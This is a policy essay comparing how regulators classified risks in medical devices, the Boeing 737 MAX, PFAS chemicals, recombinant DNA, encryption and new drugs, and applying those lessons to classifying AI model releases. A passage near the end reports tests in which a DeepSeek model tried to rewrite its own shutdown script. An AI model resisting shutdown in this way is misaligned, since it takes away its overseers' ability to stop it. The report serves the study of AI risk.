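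Most cleared devices cause little trouble. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,194 devices, of which 197 had recalls and 11 had recalls in the most serious class. Requiring approval for all of them would have meant about 290 full reviews for each serious recall, and the review might still have missed the fault. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, recommended phasing out the 510(k) route. But FDA could have caught mesh with a narrower rule, by refusing to clear a permanent implant based on its similarity to an earlier device if that device had never had a trial in the same part of the body.

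### A flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators classify failures rather than whole aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses four main categories: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The worse the category, the rarer the failure has to be. The usual limits are about one per 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one per 10 million for a hazardous one and one per billion for a catastrophic one. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

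Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines tended to push the plane's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a single sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air.

Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, this rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it promptly. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which could set off MCAS and would also shake the control column and trigger speed and altitude warnings.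 The pilots on the flights that crashed had to deal with all of these at once.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the fault and three to react. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind these figures. Several studies showed pilots taking much longer, sometimes minutes. The panel also questioned how Boeing calculated the acceptable probability of an MCAS failure in a part of the flight range where such a failure counted as hazardous. Because aircraft would be in that part only a thousandth of the time, Boeing relaxed the limit for MCAS itself from one in 10 million to one in 10,000.

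In the terms of a two-track scheme, rating the fault "major" meant judging that somebody could undo it in time. A developer makes the same judgement whenever it calls an AI agent's errors recoverable because a person is watching. That judgement has to be tested in the same way, with people who aren't expecting the fault and with every alarm that would go off at the same time.

#### How the function outgrew its class

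In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it needed more force, and raised the most it could move the stabiliser in one go from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have faced 0.6 degrees under the old limit and the full 2.5 under the new one. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot corrected it.

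When Boeing reviewed the rating, pilots repeated the simulator test and the company kept the class at major, but the review used the same assumptions about pilots. A revised assessment that year concluded that the failure would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Boeing did not send that assessment to the FAA. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had become stronger, but the engineer who reviewed its safety assessment did not.

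By then the FAA had handed much of the work to Boeing. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017, when it certified the aircraft, all of them. JATR thought delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, and some Boeing engineers working on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. Boeing also had commercial reasons to keep MCAS inconspicuous. In 2013 its officials decided to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system, partly so that regulators would not require more pilot training.

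The rules for updating an old design made the danger easier to miss. Regulators had certified the first 737 in 1967, and under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show compliance only for what it changed and whatever those changes affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so Boeing didn't have to show compliance for them, although one faulty sensor could now push the nose down. JATR believes FAA staff would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser if they had fully understood MCAS.

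#### Two crashes and a new law

A Lion Air crew was the first to encounter the fault, in October 2018. They switched off the automatic control of the stabiliser, landed safely and reported some of the warnings to an engineer. On the aircraft's next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA told airlines which emergency procedure to use but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote its flight-control software, MCAS. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency began its first detailed review of MCAS the following month. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, two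 years after certifying it.

The aircraft could be repaired, although the deaths of 346 people were irreversible. FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the strength of MCAS among the issues it reviewed, and Boeing's new software addressed all three. The repair took a long time, and the aircraft was grounded for 20 months (Shepardson, 2021, *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*).

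Congress changed the law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before it delegates approval of a critical or novel feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The agency also approves the employees who do delegated work, and supervisors who interfere with them face fines.

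These changes address the missing information more directly than they address the piecemeal review of old designs. The Department of Transportation's inspector general still lists an update of the Changed Product Rule among its open recommendations.

### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate industrial chemicals. It let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without a safety review. The manufacturer of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production, but didn't have to run any safety tests first. If the EPA took no action within that time, production could begin, even if nobody could later remove the chemical from rivers and soil.

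The exemption was practical, since no agency could have reviewed 62,000 substances at once. The larger mistake was making them so hard to review later. To order tests, the EPA generally needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that people had substantial exposure to it. To restrict one, it had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but a federal court struck down most of it in 1991. The agency did not try to use that power to ban another existing chemical until Congress changed the law.

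PFOA and PFOS were among the exempt chemicals. They belong to a large family of fluorinated compounds called PFAS, which repel water and grease. Manufacturers had used them since about 1950 in products such as non-stick pans, stain-resistant carpets and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds make them useful but also extremely slow to break down.

The companies noticed the problem long before the EPA did. 3M found fluorinated chemicals in its workers' blood in the 1970s, and DuPont found PFOA in tap water near its West Virginia plant in 1984. 3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was widespread in the blood of ordinary people. In 2001 Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle had been dying near a DuPont landfill, sent the EPA a large file of evidence from DuPont's own records. DuPont later paid $16.5 million to settle charges that it had withheld information.

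A separate settlement paid for a study of about 69,000 people who had lived or worked near the plant. By 2012, roughly sixty years after production began, its scientists had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

Voluntary agreements did more than the law to end production. 3M announced in 2000 that it would phase out PFOS, and in 2006 eight companies agreed to stop using PFOA by 2015. PFOS levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% between about 2000 and 2018, and PFOA levels by more than 70%, so part of the exposure was reversible. But the phase-out did not help people who already had cancer, and the chemicals are still in soil and groundwater, so water companies have to keep filtering them out.

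In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts, so a company can no longer start just because the agency hasn't objected. The EPA can order tests more easily and no longer has to choose the least burdensome way to regulate a chemical. It must also evaluate existing chemicals, keeping at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time and finishing each in about three years.

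The effects of an exemption can last long after its repeal. At the minimum pace of 20 chemicals every three years, the EPA would take 6,000 years to evaluate the roughly 40,000 still in use. The agency may go faster, and most chemicals will never need a full evaluation. But it has to choose which ones to examine first, and a chemical with little data can easily look like a low priority.

The exemption explains only part of the PFAS problem. Manufacturers introduced many newer PFAS after 1976, and these went through EPA review, including GenX, DuPont's replacement for PFOA. The EPA allowed production of GenX in 2009 under an order that limited releases, and in 2017 North Carolina residents learned that it was in their drinking water. Ending an exemption helps only if the review that replaces it can find the danger.

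### How the causes differ, and where AI has them

Each case had one main cause, and each cause has an exact counterpart in AI.

| Cause | What the rule let people skip | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a precedent | A trial of the mesh in the pelvic floor | Skipping a model's tests because an earlier, similar model passed them |
| Change after classification | An independent check of the stronger MCAS | Retraining a model, or giving an agent new tools, and keeping the old class |
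| Exemption of what already exists | Any review of PFOA and PFOS | Exempting systems that are already in use when a law starts |

The causes overlap. Boeing relied on similarity to an older aircraft and also changed MCAS after classifying it. Device law also had an exemption that let some class III devices of types that existed before 1976 use the 510(k) route. Of the 80 cleared devices in the serious recalls, 13 were in class III.

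If a new model is similar to one that people can already download, its developer can fairly argue that it adds little risk, since nobody can withdraw the older model. Mesh was different because surgeons could have gone back to stitches at any time. But a regulator can compare the two models only after testing the new one. A developer that asks to skip the tests because its model has the same design as the last one is making the mesh manufacturers' argument. More training can give a model a dangerous skill without changing its design.

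Change after classification is probably the most common of the three in AI, because hosted models change so often. On the approval track, the fingerprint of the weights file would reveal a change before publication. A hosted model on the trial track has no equivalent unless the agency creates one, for example by recording the exact version, tools and permissions it assessed. MCAS also shows why a developer's own re-check isn't enough. Boeing repeated its test and got the same answer because it had kept a wrong assumption.

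A law can't recall model weights already in circulation, but it can apply new rules to older systems that a provider can still withdraw. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, mostly exempts these older systems. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules take effect comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2030. A company could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without meeting the new requirements, and would have a reason not to improve it.

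How long each error lasted depended heavily on how visible the harm was. Two crashes within five months, along with flight recorder data, exposed the danger of MCAS two years after certification. Mesh injuries came one patient at a time and looked like ordinary surgical complications, and sales continued for 17 years. PFAS caused diseases that people also get for other reasons, and the evidence took decades to gather. An AI system that quietly underpays benefits is much more like mesh or PFAS than like a crashing airliner, so the agency can't count on an obvious disaster to reveal that the system is in the wrong class.

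## Risks other fields classed too high

Regulators can also put a risk in too strict a class. US officials spent years loosening their rules on gene splicing, encryption software and new medicines. Gene splicing proved much safer than scientists had feared. The encryption rules stopped working once foreigners could get the software elsewhere. The FDA found that it could review medicines faster with more reviewers.

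### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. A scientist at another laboratory objected, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

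The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume in laboratories with suitable containment. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and continued to defer a few, such as cloning toxin genes. They called the levels "interim assignments" and said scientists should revise them up or down with experience.

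The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 added an inward flow of air through the whole laboratory.
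- P4 confined all experiments to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves.

Riskier experiments also required weaker bacteria. Most scientists used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, but for some work they had to modify it further so that it depended on nutrients rare in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile.

#### How the rules got stuck

Within six months, NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines clearly needed revision, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few infection experts, who knew how unlikely the *E. coli* strain K-12 was to cause an epidemic. NIH had also included no procedure for changing the guidelines, so they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

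*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) points out that evidence was hard to get because the forbidden experiments were the ones that could have provided it. NIH planned to put DNA from a mouse virus into the K-12 strain of *E. coli* and see whether the bacteria infected mice. Opponents sued to stop the study in May 1977, and a court did not rule against them until March 1978. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected.

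By 1978 scientists had completed more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA with no sign of harm. That was weak evidence of safety by itself, because even if one study in 100 caused serious harm, there would be an 8% chance of seeing none in 250 studies.

The evidence about K-12 was more convincing. The strain could not settle in a normal human gut, and at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. They agreed only about this strain, and some scientists still worried that it might pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria. *Molecular Politics*, a history of the controversy, treats the end of the debate over hazards as a matter of politics as well as science.

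#### Who loosened them

The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and let anyone propose further changes. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met to discuss it in public and vote. NIH's director made the final decision until June 1981, when the job passed to the head of one of NIH's institutes. The committee had begun with 14 members, all scientists, and by then had 25, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

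Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the main steps that followed:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for most experiments; the least hazardous become exempt |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments; many scientists need to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with other organisms; less paperwork |
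| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 research, when about 80% of all studies used that strain |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

The committee rejected some requests from scientists to loosen the rules. In 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory.

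The 1974 pause seems like a reasonable delay for the sake of learning, since it was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment. Fredrickson, who dealt with the lawsuits and angry hearings that followed, still thought scientists facing similar uncertainty should begin with the same caution. The delay after Falmouth is harder to defend, because scientists worked for another 18 months under rules that the experts no longer believed K-12 needed. In September 1978, a Harvard team took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British government laboratory at Porton Down, because the American rules required P4 containment. The attempt failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples.

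The delay could have been much longer. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because they were easier to revise. If Congress had written the containment levels into law, each reduction might have required another act of Congress.

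### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Code-breaking had been valuable in the Second World War, and during the Cold War the US government treated encryption as military technology. Until late 1996, exporting strong encryption software required a State Department licence under the rules for munitions. Putting the software on the internet could count as exporting it, since foreigners could download it.

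Whether a company got permission depended largely on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for some products with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made an early web browser, therefore offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys.

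The permitted keys soon became too weak to protect users. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 computers. At that speed, finding a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

#### Two cases on whether code is speech

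Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. The government told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, but a few months later it withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the appeals court never issued a new ruling.

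Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code mainly does a job rather than expressing an idea. In April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful.

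The two cases put pressure on the government, but neither produced a lasting judgment that it could not require licenses for code. They are therefore a weaker precedent against requiring licenses for model weights than people often suppose.

#### How the controls came to an end

Strong encryption was already spreading abroad. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. Printed books were exempt from the export controls, so in 1997 supporters exported the source code of a newer version on paper and scanned it back into computers in Europe. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

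The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones to banks and some other businesses. From January 2000 companies could export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and anyone could publish encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or a link.

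Encryption does hide criminals and foreign governments from American intelligence agencies, so relaxing the controls does not show that the original fear was wrong. Only those agencies know how much the controls helped them. But by the late 1990s, refusing an export licence mostly meant that the foreign customer bought another country's product.

The export controls also did damage that outlasted them. In 2015, many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade keys, and researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using those keys.

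#### How far weights resemble code

Published weights resemble published code in the ways that matter most for reversibility, since nobody can recall the copies and one permissive country can undo a block elsewhere. The main differences concern how people read, reproduce and use them:

- **Reading.** A programmer can study source code in a book, but nobody can read weights, and printing those of Kimi K3 at 1,000 numbers to a page would take 2.8 billion pages.
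- **Reproducing.** A competent programmer can write a strong encryption program from a published description. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, so far fewer organisations can replace a model that a regulator blocks.
- **Using.** Encryption mainly protects its users' information, while a model that is good at hacking can also help its users attack other people.

The last two differences make a stronger case for controlling weights than there was for controlling encryption. But open models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within months, so controls on weights could become as futile as the old encryption licences, and much sooner.

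### New medicines and the drug lag

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in the late 1950s and early 1960s, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market under a 1938 law that required evidence of safety. Congress amended the law anyway in 1962 to make it stricter. Companies then also had to prove that a drug worked, and they could no longer start selling one just because the FDA had not objected in time.

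According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, the number of innovative drugs the FDA approved fell from an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70. Critics called this slowdown the "drug lag". By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

#### Peltzman's estimate and the objections to it

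In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) compared what patients saved under the 1962 US drug amendments by not buying useless drugs with what they lost because useful ones never arrived. He measured both mainly by consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay for something and what they actually pay. The losses were much larger. Overall, he estimated, the amendments hurt patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug purchases.

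The estimate drew early criticism, including a published comment from McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975). The estimate measures a drug's value by what people will pay for it, which is a poor guide when doctors choose the drug and manufacturers advertise it. That problem was part of the reason for the 1962 law. New drugs might also have become rarer without the law, because researchers had already made the easier discoveries.

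Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas tested the second point in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the causes of the British decline applied equally in America, the stricter American rules could account for the remaining halving. Britain had also tightened its rules after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

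Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes a recent argument that the 1962 law caused more deaths than thalidomide, the drug that prompted it, and did little or nothing to prevent a repeat. The claim about prevention is persuasive, because thalidomide's problem was safety and the FDA already had the power to block unsafe drugs. The claim about deaths depends on estimating how many people would have been saved by drugs that were never developed.

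#### Why few people see the victims of delay

A patient harmed by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, while someone who dies when an effective drug is still under review is counted as a death from the disease. When the FDA approved timolol in 1981 for people recovering from heart attacks, it expected the drug to save thousands of lives a year. Each month of delay had therefore probably led to hundreds of deaths, though nobody could have identified which patients the drug would have saved.

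People with AIDS changed this in the 1980s because they knew they were waiting for treatment and organised. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. When an AI model is delayed, the people it would help seldom know it, so a regulator would have to look for them, for example by asking hospitals and software maintainers what they would use the model for.

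#### Fees, deadlines and earlier evidence

Two changes in 1992 sped up approval. A new law let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and committed to reviewing the most promising drugs within 6 months and others within 12, later 10. The second change, called accelerated approval, let the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company went on to test whether patients lived longer or felt better.

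Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote the article on drug-style approval for AI, studied whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. According to the Harvard News Office (2008), he and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times more likely to be withdrawn later over safety, and two to seven times more likely to get a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label.

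Of 21 drugs approved since 1993 that were later withdrawn or given such a warning, 14 had won approval within two months of their deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA approves many drugs shortly before their deadlines, so the comparison with other drugs is better evidence than this figure alone. Psychiatric Times reports that the drugs approved just before their deadlines had not looked riskier beforehand, as they might have if they had been the first of their type. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main finding.

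Carpenter's evidence concerns last-minute decisions rather than speed in general, and he recommended relying more on extra staff and less on deadlines. The fees still look beneficial overall. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimated that they benefited consumers by $5 billion to $19 billion and producers by $11 billion to $13 billion. It converted the combined gain into the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that the FDA later withdrew. The years gained are a conversion from money, not a count of patients who lived longer, but they would still exceed the years lost even if the estimate were off by a fairly large amount.

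Accelerated approval has a more mixed record. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 that later trials had shown a clear benefit to patients for only 20 of 46 cancer drug uses approved this way between 2013 and 2017. Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

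An AI agency could copy the fees with little risk, because they pay for the same review to be done sooner. Accelerated approval is a bad model for open weights, because it lets people use a product before the main evidence arrives and depends on being able to withdraw the product later.

The original caution about medicines was therefore partly justified. Asking for proof that a drug works still seems reasonable, but making patients wait because the agency had too few reviewers produced no new information. Some of the fastest reviews also drew on as much evidence as slower ones. COVID-19 vaccines were approved quickly in 2020 after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and *Peltzman Revisited* finds very large net benefits from that quick approval. Companies saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by manufacturing doses before they knew the results.

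### What made loosening possible

Officials loosened these rules more easily when they had a scheduled review, new evidence, and the authority to change the rules without too much embarrassment.

| | Occasion for review | New evidence | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | None in 1976; regular public meetings from 1979 | Permitted experiments and studies of K-12 | NIH, on its committee's advice |
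| Encryption | No fixed date | Foreign products and broken keys | The president, under pressure from companies and courts |
| Medicines | Congress has to renew the fee law every five years | Records of approved drugs | Congress and the FDA |

A review date helps because it lets critics of a rule get a hearing without first winning a political fight. But it can't replace evidence, because a committee that meets every three months with nothing new to read will probably keep the rule it has.

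Permitted experiments were the best source of evidence about the risks. NIH allowed most recombinant DNA work under containment, so scientists learned about the E. coli strain K-12 while the riskiest experiments were still prohibited. AI developers can do something similar by releasing smaller versions of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

The body in charge must also be able to admit that it was too strict. This was easier for NIH than it would be for most regulators, because NIH funded the research and wanted it to succeed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called that a conflict of interest. NIH partly answered such concerns by publishing its records and adding people from outside science to the committee. An AI agency would probably lean towards refusal, as the FDA does, so it would help if a separate body, such as the appeals panel, could reopen old refusals.

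A strict rule can also last because it prevents people from collecting the evidence that would end it. In 1970 the US government put cannabis in its most restrictive class of drugs, partly because it had no accepted medical use. For the next fifty years, American scientists could legally get cannabis for medical research from only one farm, at the University of Mississippi. The shortage of good trials then became a reason to keep the drug in that class.

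An agency that refuses an open-weight release could therefore pay for a test and say in advance which result would lead it to reverse the refusal. If it fears that a novice could use the model to make a pathogen, for example, a secure laboratory could measure how much the model helps novices with harmless stand-in tasks. A developer that had moved on to a newer model would have little reason to pay for the test, and its competitors would have no reason to.

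## Changing a class and limiting damage after a wrong one

An agency that wrongly refuses an open-weight release can allow it a month later, but if it wrongly approves one, the weights stay public even after it corrects its records. A doubtful release should therefore start on the approval track, and moving an irreversible action onto that track should be quicker than moving it off. Recoverable actions don't need this bias, because the agency can correct a mistake in either direction.

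This asymmetry also gives the agency an excuse to wait forever, since it can always argue that it will know more next month. In the two-period example, releasing an irreversible product with a 7% risk is worth 5.3, and waiting is worth 9.3. But the 9.3 assumes that everyone learns the truth during the wait. If nobody does, the regulator faces the same risk with only one period of benefit left. It should then refuse, and the wait has gained nothing. If q is the chance of learning the truth in time, waiting is better only when

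9.3 × q > 5.3

so q has to be above about 57%.

At this level of risk, a block is worth having only while the agency is likely to learn something. Blocks should therefore lapse unless the agency renews them. To renew one, the agency would have to either name the test it is waiting for and the date it expects the result, or show that the risk is high enough to justify a block even if nobody learns anything more, which in the example means above 9.5%.

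A block can lapse without a decision, even though the agency's silence on a new application counts as a refusal, because the agency has already examined a blocked model and knows when the block ends. But the agency could still forget the deadline, and the weights would then go online permanently. The developer should therefore have to announce the expiry 30 days ahead and wait 14 days after it before publishing, as it would after an approval.

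Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. A company can extend or abandon a voluntary delay like this without asking anyone, so the example shows only that developers can plan around a pause with a set end date.

### A procedure for reclassification

Every class should be provisional and apply only to the version the agency assessed. Its expiry date depends on the decision:

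- A trial's class lasts until the trial's planned end.
- A refusal to allow publication lasts 90 days and is renewable.
- An approval that the developer hasn't used lapses after 60 days. Until the weights are out, the agency can withdraw an approval as easily as a refusal.

Four events force a review before the expiry date.

The agency reviews the class when a model reaches a set score on a test of a dangerous skill. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that twelve companies' policies already set capability thresholds beyond which a model needs new safeguards. The agency should be able to update its thresholds itself, because thresholds fixed in law can quickly go out of date. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months,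 DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1.

**A serious incident.** This should include near misses, for the reasons that apply to incident reports during a trial.

A material modification can take a function beyond its original class, as happened with the 737 MAX. Winter and Bullock note that under the EU AI Act it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. An agency can avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the changes that count as material, such as new tools, wider permissions or further training.

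Releasing a model usually adds less marginal risk when a comparable model has already been published elsewhere, and DeepSeek has built its policy around this. In December 2026 it announced that it would approve hosting and open-weight release separately, and would sort each model into one of three tiers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns a tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

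| Tier | Compared with other models in that risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, plus written evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

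Because DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest ones available at the time, a rival's release can lower a model's tier without any change to the model. A drop from L2 to L1 makes sense, because people can already download something stronger. A drop from L3 to L2 is harder to justify, because a better closed model, whose weights nobody can download, doesn't make DeepSeek's weights any less dangerous. An agency that copied the scheme should lower a class only when a comparable open model appears.

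DeepSeek also tests models without the filters that protect its hosted service. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy is weaker on independence. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee draws its members from the company's own teams, including product and operations, and invites outside experts only when necessary.

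### A fast route for raising a class

The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can act on a hosted model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department sent a secret letter without warning that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide. The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its legal authority.

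The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard it was to keep the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That seems overstated for open models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the letter, as Lawfare notes, but no open model matched Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks until November.

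An agency can keep the speed of the June letter without the secrecy by giving one senior official the same power as an assigned evaluator to raise a class immediately for 30 days. Anyone who used this power would have to publish a short statement of reasons, and the change would apply only to the named permission. Lowering the class of an irreversible action would take longer, because it would require new evidence and the appeals panel could object.

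### Twelve months with an imaginary model

Suppose a developer wants to host a model called Heron and later publish its weights. The agency measures hacking ability with a simulated 32-step attack. Heron shows no unusual ability in biology.

| Month | Event | Agency's response |
|---|---|---|
| January | Heron completes 20 steps. The best open model completes 12. | Allows a six-month hosted trial. Refuses publication for 90 days, while outsiders retrain Heron and software makers use it to find flaws. |
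| April | The outsiders remove Heron's safeguards within a day. | Renews the refusal for 90 days. |
| May | The developer wants Heron to pay customers' bills. | Reviews the modification and allows payments of up to £50. |
| June | Heron pays 40 fake invoices of £45 each. | An evaluator moves payments to the approval track that day. The developer refunds £1,800. |
| July | The developer adds a check that catches fake invoices. Software makers have fixed about half the flaws Heron found. | Lets the June restriction lapse. Allows a general hosted launch. Renews the refusal to publish. |
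| August | A foreign developer publishes an open model that completes 19 steps. | Reviews Heron within 14 days and approves publication of the January version. |
| September | After the 14-day gap, the developer publishes Heron. It also applies to publish an update that completes 25 steps. | Refuses the update for 90 days. |
| December | A hobbyist finds a way to get the published Heron through 26 steps. | Warns software makers and renews the refusal of the update. |

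The refusals kept the weights of any model as strong as Heron off the internet for about seven months, until the foreign model appeared. Software makers had access throughout. Without the August review, the refusal would have run until late September and achieved very little in its last weeks. A permanent refusal would still be in force, although people could already download a model almost as good.

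The June alarm was partly false, since the problem was a missing check and not the model. Because of the alarm, customers went without automatic payments for a month. If the agency had needed to investigate for a month before acting, and fraud had continued at June's rate, the developer might have had to refund many times more.

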